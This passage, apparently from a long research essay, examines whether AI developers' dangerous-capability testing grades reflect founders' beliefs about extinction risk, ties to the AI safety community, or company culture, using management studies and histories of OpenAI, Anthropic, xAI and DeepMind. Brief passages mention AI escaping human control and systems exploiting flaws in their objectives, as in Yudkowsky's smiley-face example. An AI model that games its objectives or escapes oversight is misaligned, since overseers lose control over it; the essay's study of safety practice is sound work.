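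The result is fragile because several labels are debatable. Zuckerberg had softened his position by 2024, and Meta has talked more about catastrophic risk since it changed its AI leadership in 2025, so Meta could count as concerned. The case for counting Z.ai as concerned is weak. Zhang signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and he and the company's chief scientist have acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks, but Z.ai doesn't discuss those risks in its corporate communications. Google DeepMind's label depends on whether it is based on Hassabis's view or Pichai's.

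| Coding | Concerned average | Dismissive average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.52 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Meta counts as concerned | 1.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
| Z.ai counts as silent | 1.90 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Both of these changes | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind counts as dismissive | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.13 |

Moving Meta out of the dismissive group leaves only Mistral in it and widens the testing gap by about 70%. Reclassifying Google DeepMind nearly eliminates the gap. In each case, the data on what companies test stay the same.

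Reclassifying Musk and Zhang as unconcerned because their companies disclosed so little would raise the concerned group's average to 2.3, but it would also ruin the comparison. If a researcher infers founders' beliefs from their companies' testing, belief will predict testing whether or not the two are really related.

### Adding ties to the comparison

A simple way to code ties is to ask whether a developer has ever had a well-known link to the safety community through a founder, early funder, adviser or staff member. Outside evaluators don't count, because using them already raises a developer's grade.

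Four developers qualify: Anthropic through its investor Tallinn, Google DeepMind through Legg, OpenAI through its former employee Christiano, and xAI through its adviser Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

Z.ai, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no comparably well-known links. Zhang signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute organised, but that doesn't make anyone at the institute his adviser or funder. Meta is borderline because Alexandr Wang, who now runs its superintelligence lab, wrote a paper on superintelligence with Hendrycks before he joined. Meta counts here as having no links, since a joint paper isn't one of the four kinds.

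| Leader's stance and company's ties | Graded C+ | Graded D+ or D- | Graded F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, with ties | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | xAI | – |
| Concerned, without ties | – | – | Z.ai |
| Dismissive, with ties | – | – | – |
| Dismissive, without ties | – | Meta | Mistral |
| Silent, with ties | – | – | – |
| Silent, without ties | – | – | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |

The four developers with ties average 1.90 and the five without average 0.26. Ties separate the high grades from the low ones somewhat better than concern does, since the five concerned developers average 1.52 and the other four 0.33. The two groupings differ only in Z.ai, which is concerned but has no ties.

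Any attempt to separate the effect of belief from that of ties also depends mostly on Z.ai. Among developers with concerned leaders, it is the only one without ties and the only one with an F, as one would expect if ties mattered. Among developers without ties, Z.ai did no better than the two with silent leaders and worse than Meta, despite having a concerned leader. Taken at face value, these comparisons would mean that ties matter and belief doesn't.

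One company is far too little evidence for that conclusion, especially when its leader's concern is so thinly documented. If Zhang is less worried than his signature suggests, Z.ai belongs in another row and is no longer evidence against belief as the explanation. Errors in measuring belief tend to make ties to the AI safety community look more important than they are, and that may have happened here.

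None of the nine companies has both a dismissive or silent leader and ties to the AI safety community, so they can't show whether ties increase testing without changing a founder's mind. There is also no company with a concerned leader, no ties and a C+, which would be good evidence that a leader's concern is enough without the community's help.

xAI is awkward for both explanations. Despite Musk's warnings and Hendrycks's advice, it received a D-. Perhaps one adviser is too weak a tie to change much. The coding can't show this, because it treats Hendrycks's role at xAI as equal to Tallinn's investment in Anthropic.

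### Unworried leaders whose companies have frameworks

The index doesn't cover Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or Cohere (a Canadian developer), but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes all four among its twelve companies with published frameworks. Nadella at Microsoft, Huang at Nvidia and Bezos at Amazon have all sounded unworried, so a leader's lack of concern evidently doesn't stop a company from publishing a framework.

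METR found that nine of the twelve policies, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, specified how often the company would run its evaluations. The exceptions were Nvidia's, Cohere's and xAI's. On this point, two companies with unworried leaders had made a more definite promise than Musk's xAI. Several of the twelve companies have revised their policies since METR compared them.

These four companies come closest to being discordant cases, but they are weak examples. Microsoft's Kevin Scott, unlike Nadella, signed the extinction statement. Bezos founded Amazon but is no longer its chief executive. Leading developers also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would write frameworks, so publishing one may reflect that pledge more than anyone's view of extinction. To find out whether a dismissive leader can run a company that tests thoroughly, someone would have to grade the four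 companies' disclosed tests, not just their plans, in the same way as the nine in the index.

### Who discloses, and to whom

The index can't distinguish a developer that ran no tests from one that kept the results to itself. For example, when critics complained in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, Hendrycks replied that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", according to Fortune (2025), but he gave no results. Those tests would not have raised xAI's score on a measure like the index's.

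Undisclosed testing probably makes the gap in testing between developers with worried founders and those with dismissive ones look larger than it is. A founder who dismisses extinction risk may let engineers test for cyber risks but see no point in publishing the results for people who worry about extinction. Chinese developers have another reason to publish little, because they answer to regulators for the security assessments that Chinese rules require before release. But no binding national rule in China covers tests for the most extreme risks, so regulators may not have unpublished results from such tests.

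The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Because it belongs to the safety community, companies with ties to that community may be more willing to answer its questions. Three of the four developers with ties completed the 2026 survey, compared with two of the five without. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond.

Ties could therefore raise a company's grade by making it more forthcoming, even if they had no effect on its testing. OpenAI, for example, used the survey to explain how long outside evaluators had access to its models and which evaluators had financial relationships with the company. But answering doesn't guarantee a better grade. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, and it received an F. The survey also probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the leading developers describe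 their tests at length in public system cards.

The reviewers' own views may matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the panel's members share serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. It argues that customers who download a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent researchers can examine the model. This is a reasonable defence of leaving some safeguards to customers, but a weak defence of not testing. Mistral can't withdraw public weights if someone finds that the model helps with a weapon, so it has more reason to check before release.

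One of the six indicators also favours developers with ties to the safety community. Developers score higher on it if outsiders test their models before release, and some of the usual outsiders, such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, belong to that community. Leaving evaluators out when coding ties reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it, because a company with friends in the community can presumably find an evaluator more easily.

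A developer's distance from the frontier, its release of open weights and its jurisdiction could also explain its grade. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI say their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and the same four developers have ties to the AI safety community. All three Chinese developers received an F, whether their leaders had voiced concern or stayed silent.

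## How do a founder's beliefs and a company's culture shape both ties and testing?

Founders don't run biology tests themselves. If their beliefs explain why some developers earned a C+ for risk assessment and others an F, those beliefs must influence the people who run the tests, through decisions about hiring, money and release dates. Management researchers have tried since the 1970s to measure how much leaders change what their companies do, and they still disagree.

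### From a founder's belief to a tie or a test

A founder's beliefs probably act first by directing the founder's attention. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos built a theoretical model in which managers can't attend to everything that matters. In complex environments, managers divide their attention in ways that magnify small initial differences between them, so their firms end up behaving very differently. Nobody has tested the model on AI developers, but it seems to fit them. A founder has chips, lawsuits, customers and rivals to think about, and a founder who thinks the idea of an AI escaping control is silly will probably never get round to asking whether the company's own model could do it.

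Hiring affects both ties and testing. Suppose a worried founder wants someone to lead work on catastrophic risks. Many of the people qualified for the job come from the AI safety community, so hiring one gives the developer a tie to the community and someone who can design tests. A researcher would see ties and testing rise together and might conclude that the tie led to the testing. To check, the researcher would have to know what the founder would have done if the candidate had turned the job down. A determined founder would have hired somebody else, perhaps a virologist with no links to the community, and run much the same tests.

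A company's investors are evidence of its founder's beliefs only when the founder could choose among investors. A sought-after company can turn down investors who would push for speed, or pick one who shares the founder's worries, but a struggling company takes whatever money it is offered.

Founders also decide who may examine a model before release. In July 2026 Musk proposed that leading developers review each other's most advanced models, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The plan would increase outside testing without giving xAI a funder, adviser or evaluator from the safety community. A founder's worry can therefore lead to testing without ties to that community. A study of many such companies would find that ties matter less than they seem to now.

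Good elicitation requires paid specialists and computing time that could go to training or customers. The founder's power over the release date may matter more than either. A team that can't postpone a launch has to choose tests that fit the schedule, and a worrying result is much less useful after the launch.

A dismissive founder might still approve a benchmark that takes little time or money because an engineer asked for it. Belief should matter most for steps that take a lot of either, such as long elicitation, trials with human volunteers and delays. But even among the companies with worried founders, none had run a controlled human trial on the model graded in the index.

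### Do leaders change what companies do?

In 1984, Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed upper echelons theory, which holds that organisations partly reflect their top managers because managers' values and experience affect how they see their choices. Other scholars thought that leaders mattered much less, because companies change slowly and face pressure to behave like their peers. If those scholars are right, Mistral would test about as little under a founder worried about AI risk as it does under Mensch.

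Comparing companies with different leaders can't settle the matter, because the companies differ in other ways too. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, dealt with part of this problem by following managers who changed employers. They tracked slightly more than 500 top managers across about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999, counting only managers who had spent at least three years at each firm. In simplified form, they modelled each firm's policies as

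policy = year + firm + the firm's current circumstances + manager + unexplained remainder

The firm term captures lasting differences between companies, so the manager term captures only habits that a manager showed at more than one company.

Adding the managers increased the share of variation that the model explained by more than four percentage points on average. The increase was 5 points for research and development, perhaps the closest of these policies to safety testing, and about 11 for the number of acquisitions. The other terms had often explained most of the variation already, which left less for the managers to explain, but the differences between individual managers were large. The firms made about 0.7 acquisitions a year on average. A manager a quarter of the way up the ranking was associated with 0.49 fewer, and one three-quarters of the way up with 0.44 more.

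Bertrand and Schoar also checked the timing by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early. In that test, the manager's record at the first firm predicted almost nothing about the second firm's policies. The policies changed after the manager arrived, as we'd expect if managers caused the changes. Still, Bertrand and Schoar said they weren't estimating a causal effect, because firms don't choose their executives at random.

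A board that has already decided to expand may look for a chief executive who likes to expand. The expansion then begins when the new executive arrives, so the executive appears to have caused it even though the board made the decision. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to rule this out by studying departures that the firm hadn't chosen. Their summary of an earlier version, in Small's *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), describes a sample of 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and departures caused by death, ill health and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement.

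After these departures, asset growth, investment, debt and profitability changed no more than usual. Policies changed more than usual after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues thought managers' styles probably had effects, but that boards foresaw those effects and chose managers accordingly.

Debt and investment are very different from safety testing, however. Corporate social responsibility, meaning spending and policies that benefit people other than shareholders, is a closer match because the law doesn't require it and a leader can choose how much to do. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) used ratings of American companies to estimate how much of the variation in social responsibility depends on who is chief executive. The estimates varied more than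 fourfold depending on the method.

| What the method compares | Chief executives | Variation attributed to them |
|---|---|---|
| Each chief executive with the predecessor's record | 1,199 | 29.8% |
| The same, after a death, ill health or ordinary retirement | 359 transitions | 26.9% |
| Years, industries, firms and leaders, all estimated together | 1,935 | 22.3% |
| Leaders who ran two firms, plus others at those firms | 159 | 15.3% |
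| Each chief executive with the firm's long-run average | 1,935 | 12.7% |
| Only leaders who ran two firms | 48 | 6.8% |

Wernicke and colleagues prefer comparing a chief executive with the predecessor. They give the example of a firm that scores 5 under its first leader, 10 under its second and 12 under its third. The second leader added 5 points compared with the first, but only 1 compared with the average of all three, partly because that average includes the third leader's higher score.

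That is a sensible reason to distrust the lower figures, but the higher ones may be too high. Wernicke and colleagues answer Fee and colleagues by pointing out that the estimate falls only slightly, from 29.8% to 26.9%, when they limit it to departures that the firm didn't choose. But they didn't test, as Fee and colleagues had, whether policies changed *more than usual* after such departures. If a company's rating drifted upwards for some other reason during a chief executive's tenure, they would wrongly attribute the rise to the chief executive. The true figure could lie anywhere in the table's range.

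These estimates combine the effects of a chief executive's skill, contacts and temperament, so they don't show which qualities matter. Chin, Hambrick and Treviño came closer to measuring belief in *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013). They coded the political donations that 249 chief executives made in the ten years before taking the job, so the donations couldn't have been a response to it. Companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances in social responsibility than companies with conservative ones, and the effect was larger when the chief executive had more power. Not every later study has found the same link.

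Liberal chief executives also kept up their companies' social responsibility efforts when profits were poor. Conservative ones were "fair weather supporters", according to a passage from the paper that appears in Business and Management INK's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013). The same pattern might exist in AI. A founder who doubts that testing matters could run plenty of tests while the company is ahead and drop them when a rival catches up. Comparing developers in a good year would miss this difference between founders.

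### What carries over to founders of AI companies

Bertrand and Schoar's method can't separate a leader's influence from the company's own character if the leader has only ever led one company. Zuckerberg, Mensch and Liang have each led only one AI developer. The method that Wernicke and colleagues prefer requires a predecessor, which founders don't have.

Dario Amodei is the closest example of a manager who moved between companies, since he was a senior executive at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic. Both companies now test a lot. But he left OpenAI before it did most of the dangerous capability testing that counts toward its index score, so his career is a weak natural experiment.

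Founders probably matter more than the hired executives in these studies, because a founder with voting control and billions of dollars to spend has a lot of freedom. Chin and colleagues found that power amplifies the effect of a leader's politics. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo found that managers had more influence on how closely a firm's share price follows the wider market when the firm was smaller or had no independent board. Wernicke and colleagues attributed 32.9% of the variation in social responsibility to chief executives when they had inherited plenty of spare resources, and 27.0% when they had inherited few.

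The objection from Fee and colleagues is also weaker for founders, because no board sought someone with Musk's views to run xAI. It still applies in part, because investors and early employees choose which founders to back. Anthropic might never have grown large enough to appear in the index without investors who wanted to fund a worried founder.

Wernicke and colleagues, however, expect chief executives to matter less where regulation is heavy. If they are right, new laws mean that founders' beliefs will explain less about testing in 2027 than they did in 2024.

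The 30% figure describes variation among hundreds of large American companies, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so we can't conclude from it that founders' beliefs account for 30% of the gap in testing between developers with ties and those without. The gap also depends on how closely founders' beliefs correlate with ties, which none of these studies measured.

### How like-minded people collect in a company

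A founder can't personally supervise thousands of employees. Schein (1983) examined how founders nevertheless create and embed an organisation's culture, and what happens when they hand over to professional managers. Founders embed culture partly through what they pay attention to and how they make decisions. Later, the company's structures and procedures reinforce the founders' assumptions.

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider thought that people mattered more than procedures. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), he describes a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, the organisations hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. With each round the staff become more alike, and culture is largely the result of who stays.

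In an AI company, the cycle might begin with a founder who talks publicly about catastrophe. Engineers who share the worry apply, and like-minded employees interview them. People who find the subject embarrassing take jobs elsewhere. A few years later, even if the founder had lost interest in the biology tests, the staff would object to cancelling them. Schneider thought his model helped explain why organisations are hard to change.

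The evidence for the cycle is mixed. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. With so many managers, though, even a slight resemblance can be statistically significant. The experiment in *Do People Make the Place?* gave weaker support. Participants chose between job offers from two organisations, and the people who chose each one differed in their need for achievement but not in the other needs measured.

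People's views may also change after they join. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization?*, followed the political donations of executives at 823 American firms between 2000 and 2022. When a chief executive had strong political views, colleagues' donations gradually moved towards the chief executive's side, though the shift became detectable only after several years of working together. These chief executives were no more likely than others to appoint people who already agreed with them.

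Hudson measured executives' public behavior, and their private opinions may not have changed. This is a reason not to treat public statements by AI company employees as independent evidence about culture, because an employee of a worried founder may learn to sound worried. Hudson also studied only top executives. The engineers who design tests spend less time with the founder, and because other companies are eager to hire them, leaving is easier for them than adapting.

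### OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic

In 2017, OpenAI's technical safety team consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei was worried that AI developers would race each other and neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body.

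Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes this account from The New Yorker and describes years of conflict between a safety-first group around Amodei and a business-first group around Brockman, which Brockman usually won. Amodei often argued that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

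Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the safety community, wrote the essay to show that AI leaders sincerely believe their warnings. Hedley was on one side of the dispute, and Brockman may remember it differently. Executives also ordinarily ask how a plan helps the company. Still, the conflict fits with the departure of Amodei and several colleagues around the end of 2020 and their founding of Anthropic in 2021.

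In Schneider's terms, this was attrition followed by a new round of attraction. People who didn't fit left together and started a company that appealed to others like them. Attrition continued at both companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which he thought was "gambling with our lives".

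OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+ for risk assessment in June 2026, even though OpenAI had lost many of its most worried people in the split. If culture alone determined testing, OpenAI should have ended up testing much less than Anthropic. Some worried staff stayed, and others joined later. By his own account, Altman had worried about superhuman AI since before OpenAI existed. OpenAI may also have wanted to match Anthropic. It built up most of its testing after the split, so the tests didn't depend on the people who had left.

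After Christiano left OpenAI, he helped it as an outside evaluator when his research centre tested GPT-4. OpenAI had lost a worried employee but kept a tie to the safety community.

It is hard to say whose beliefs should count as the founder's in this case. OpenAI had several co-founders in 2017, and Amodei, who wasn't one of them, had more influence on its safety work than some of them did. A researcher who coded only Altman's beliefs would miss the dispute.

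The split also weakens any comparison that includes both companies. Anthropic's first leaders, and presumably some of their habits, came from OpenAI. Two of the three developers with a C+ therefore share a history, so counting them as separate cases overstates the evidence for the influence of ties or of worried founders.

### xAI's safety staff

The culture described in accounts of xAI seems not to match its founder's warnings about extinction. In February 2026, two unnamed former employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety. One called safety a "dead org" there, and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", as Tangermann reports in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. The second also alleged that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship, and that employees survived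 by keeping quiet and doing what he wanted.

Musk explained the departures that month differently, saying that xAI had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had to part with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He answered the claim about the safety team by saying "Everyone's job is safety", which became a headline on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange (*Everyone's job is safety*, 2026).

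His reply makes some sense, because when a company has a separate safety department, everyone else can treat safety as somebody else's problem. But testing whether a model can help with virology takes people who know virology and have time to run the test, and engineers with a product to launch may have neither the knowledge nor the time. When the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence a few months later, it found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

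The former employees' complaints also had more to do with Grok's sexual images and unrestricted chat than with dangerous capability tests. A company can be careful about bioweapons even if it is careless about offensive images, although xAI's D- for risk assessment doesn't suggest that it was. In August 2026, six months after the reports, the company published its most detailed account so far of its dangerous capability tests. Either the claim of "zero safety" was exaggerated, or the company rebuilt some of what it had lost, or people outside any safety team ran the tests.

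By February 2026, xAI had lost six of its twelve co-founders, including Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, the two who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. This is only weak evidence that founders worried about AI risk were more likely to leave, because if signing had nothing to do with leaving, there would still be about one chance in four that both signatories would be among the six. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports that Babuschkin left to start a venture capital firm and that the exact reasons for the latest departures were unclear. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder in charge of research and safety, thanked Musk when he left and said he would stay close to the team.

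Norman Mu's departure may have mattered more for testing, because he led the safety team that produced xAI's first risk management framework and first model cards.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes the most specific allegation. In a lawsuit he filed in California in June 2026, he says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI wasn't prioritizing safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give a planned presentation to its leaders about safety problems (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Kim was concerned that Grok could stir up discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report on the complaint. In October he testified at a New York City Council hearing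 (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026).

These are a plaintiff's claims, and Kim has an interest in how people see them. If they are true, they are better evidence than the anonymous quotations, because at least part of his concern was about a dangerous capability and he wanted to raise it with the people in charge. They would also show that some xAI employees wanted more safety work than the company's leaders did.

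Kim now runs an AI safety think tank, Claims Journal reports in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A researcher who counts former employees as ties, as one might with Christiano and OpenAI, would have to record a new tie between xAI and the safety community, even though Kim is suing xAI.

The former employees also complained that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company trying to catch up has less time for testing, whatever its founder believes, so their account supports commercial pressure as an explanation at least as well as Musk's beliefs.

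Suppose, though, that they are right about Musk and censorship. He could then sincerely fear an AI takeover while despising much of what other companies' safety teams do, such as stopping chatbots from giving offence. People who might have tested for takeover risk would hear him mock safety and work elsewhere. Musk's beliefs would then have created a culture that hinders testing for the takeover he fears.

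### Is culture a separate cause?

If a company's culture comes only from its founder's beliefs, it is a mediator, and researchers who have measured those beliefs accurately can ignore it. If the culture also has other sources, such as the university departments the first engineers came from or the company that bought the developer, it can be a second confounder.

Suppose two founders are equally worried about catastrophe. One hired mostly from research groups where people often discuss AI risk, and the staff's average concern is 7 on a ten-point scale. The other hired from an advertising business, and the average is 3. Each point of staff concern adds 4 points to a developer's testing score, and only the more concerned staff have sought out ties to the safety community. If the ties have no effect, the difference in testing is still

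4 × (7 − 3) = 16 points

A study that adjusted only for founder belief would wrongly attribute all 16 points to ties. If staff concern had depended only on the founder's, both companies would have had the same score.

Adjusting for staff concern as well could remove part of the community's influence from the estimate, just as adjusting for a founder's belief does when the community produced that belief. Hires from the safety community count as ties, and they may make their colleagues more concerned. A researcher would therefore need to measure staff concern before those hires arrived.

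Research on other industries somewhat supports the idea that culture is a separate cause. *Red, blue, and purple firms* (Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, 2017) used employees' political donations to measure the ideology of Fortune 500 companies. Companies with more liberal employees made greater advances in social responsibility. The link was stronger in companies that depended heavily on their employees' skills and in industries where few other companies took social responsibility seriously. AI developers also depend on skilled employees, who can threaten to leave if they dislike what the company is doing.

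Other scholars cite the same study as finding no link between a chief executive's own politics and social responsibility. Chief executives may still matter, because if they influence a company by changing who works there, an analysis that already accounts for the employees would find little further effect from the chief executive. Gupta and colleagues also found that employees' ideology mattered more when the chief executive had been at the company for a long time, which suggests that the influences of leaders and employees are hard to separate. Hudson's evidence that executives drift towards their chief executive is a better reason to think that leaders influence a company through its culture, at least near the top.

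The most informative events would change either the founder or the staff, but not both. If a company replaced its leader and kept its engineers, testing should change quickly if it had depended on the leader's belief, and slowly or not at all if the staff had been sustaining it. xAI is a rough example of the opposite case. Musk stayed, much of the safety staff left, and the company later published more testing. Taken alone, this suggests that the testing didn't depend on those people, but the company had other reasons to publish tests. California's law had applied since January, and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, was preparing to go public.

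Internal records would be better evidence than any of this. They could show who first proposed a test, who paid for it, whether anyone asked to delay a release because of the result, and what the founder replied. If tests usually began with a request from the founder, culture would look like a channel for the founder's beliefs. If engineers proposed them and a reluctant founder gave in, culture would be a separate cause. Anonymous surveys of staff at several developers could also help, as long as researchers asked new recruits what they had believed before joining.

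Judging by the evidence so far, founders' beliefs probably shape culture more at some companies than at others. Musk appears to have enough control at xAI that its culture mostly reflects his preferences, including some that conflict with his warnings. In 2017, two groups at OpenAI disagreed about the company's purpose despite having the same founders, so the founders' beliefs can't have completely determined its culture.

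## Did the safety community shape founders' beliefs in the first place?

Whether a study should adjust for founder belief depends on where the belief came from. If the safety community persuaded a founder that AI was dangerous, the belief is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the community's influence from the estimate.

Transcripts, blog posts and court exhibits are much better evidence of which founders met whom, and when, than of who changed whose mind.

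### DeepMind's founders and early investors

Shane Legg had contact with the safety community before DeepMind existed. His doctoral thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence and won the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize, according to TED AI's *Shane Legg*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was then called the Singularity Institute. The prize can't have drawn Legg to the subject, because he had already written the thesis. He could also have worked on defining machine intelligence without fearing it, so the prize doesn't show when he began to worry or whether anyone persuaded him.

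Demis Hassabis's best-known early contact with the safety community looks more like fundraising than persuasion. He met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual AI conference and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people. Thiel funded the conference, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at MIRI whose writing did much to start the safety community, hosted it. The meeting isn't evidence that the community persuaded Hassabis or that he already agreed with it, because a founder who needs money goes where the investors are. Hassabis may have absorbed some of his concern from Legg, in which case the community influenced him indirectly.

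Jaan Tallinn hoped that the community would influence developers. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), he told its co-founder Holden Karnofsky that the Singularity Summit was valuable for spreading ideas about AI risk. He also quoted a Google developer who had urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying.

Tallinn later corrected a claim that he had funded DeepMind from the start, in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He said he had missed the first round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. A stake that small may help an investor be heard, but it doesn't let him decide what the company tests.

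### Amodei's argument with Yudkowsky

On 27 October 2013, MIRI's leaders met Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt to argue about its strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. MIRI (2014) described all three as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety.

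Amodei wasn't a follower of MIRI when he came to the meeting. Karnofsky opened it by saying that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed, according to the transcript MIRI (2014) released. Yudkowsky then described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, until it becomes powerful enough to cover the world in smiley faces instead. Amodei thought this would be a very strange AI, since it would need a detailed understanding of people and yet have an absurdly brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiley faces, and that its programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood its goal.

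Amodei also suggested that many potentially catastrophic AIs would first make crippling mistakes about how the world works, and that safety and competence might therefore go together to some extent. According to MIRI's summary, he and Steinhardt still found the class of failure in the smiley-face example implausible.

The transcript shows that Amodei took the subject seriously before he worked in the technology industry, as Alexander points out, but it doesn't show how he came to do so. Amodei mostly resisted Yudkowsky's attempts to persuade him.

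Amodei may have changed his mind later. In 2016 he, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses AI systems that exploit flaws in their objectives or misbehave in unfamiliar conditions. These problems are closely related to the smiley-face failure. Yudkowsky could have influenced him, but so could Christiano or a couple of years of training neural networks.

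The claim that the community persuaded Amodei is also hard to interpret, because he was already a member of it in 2013, by MIRI's description. If he and his friends talked one another into worrying about AI, he both influenced the community and was influenced by it. A study that treats founders and the community as separate groups cannot classify him well.

### Musk, Bostrom's book and Larry Page

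At first glance, Elon Musk seems the clearest case of persuasion. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI far more capable than people could escape human control. In August Musk recommended it on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety.

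But Musk was worried about AI before Bostrom's book came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, and at the 2026 trial he testified that he had worried about AI since childhood. Bostrom probably gave him better arguments for a fear he already had. The grant is a tie to the safety community that resulted from his belief, although the book may have made that belief strong enough to act on.

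Musk himself credits Google's co-founder Larry Page with shaping his beliefs about AI. He told the jury at the OpenAI trial that his concerns crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk said OpenAI existed because of that insult. But *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Page was replying to Musk's question about what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Since Musk raised the danger first, the conversation may explain why he founded a rival to Google but not why he was afraid of AI.

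Musk also had an interest in telling the story this way, since he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects the founders' correspondence, guesses that Musk would have found some other criticism of his competitors if Page had been more tactful, which seems plausible.

If Musk's account is accurate, Page heard the argument for extinction risk from a friend and rejected it. A 2014 meeting with Musk didn't persuade Mark Zuckerberg either. Anyone who studies only the founders who ended up worried will leave these two out and overestimate how persuasive the argument is.

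Musk soon began spreading the argument himself. He testified that he had warned President Obama about AI in 2015 and had talked about its safety to "anyone and everyone", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

### The people who read Altman's drafts

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, one of two blog posts from early 2015, Sam Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He had planned to write only the second post, about what to do, but readers of his drafts convinced him to first explain why anyone should be afraid.

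The second post, which appears in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, thanks seven of these readers. Three of them had been at the 2013 meeting: Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then MIRI's executive director. Altman singled out Amodei, writing "especially Dario".

This is the best evidence that the community influenced what a founder said about extinction. It is weaker evidence about what Altman believed, because someone who plans to write only about solutions already thinks there is a problem. He also gave a reason of his own. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their objectives in ways nobody predicted.

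The second post is more relevant to testing than the famous line about the greatest threat to humanity. In it, Altman proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do, and that outsiders review parts of the code. So he believed that AI could be catastrophic and that checking it was worth trying, though he doubted his safeguards would stop anything except accidents. The drafts and readers' comments on them would show which of these ideas were his own.

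### What the court exhibits add

Musk and Altman agreed about AI safety before they became partners. Emails made public by Musk's lawsuit show that in June 2015 Altman proposed an AI lab where safety would be "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied "Agree on all" (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). Musk testified that Altman was not well known when they met but agreed with him on AI safety, which was very important to Musk (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributes their bond to a shared wish to build AI more safely than Google or Facebook would.

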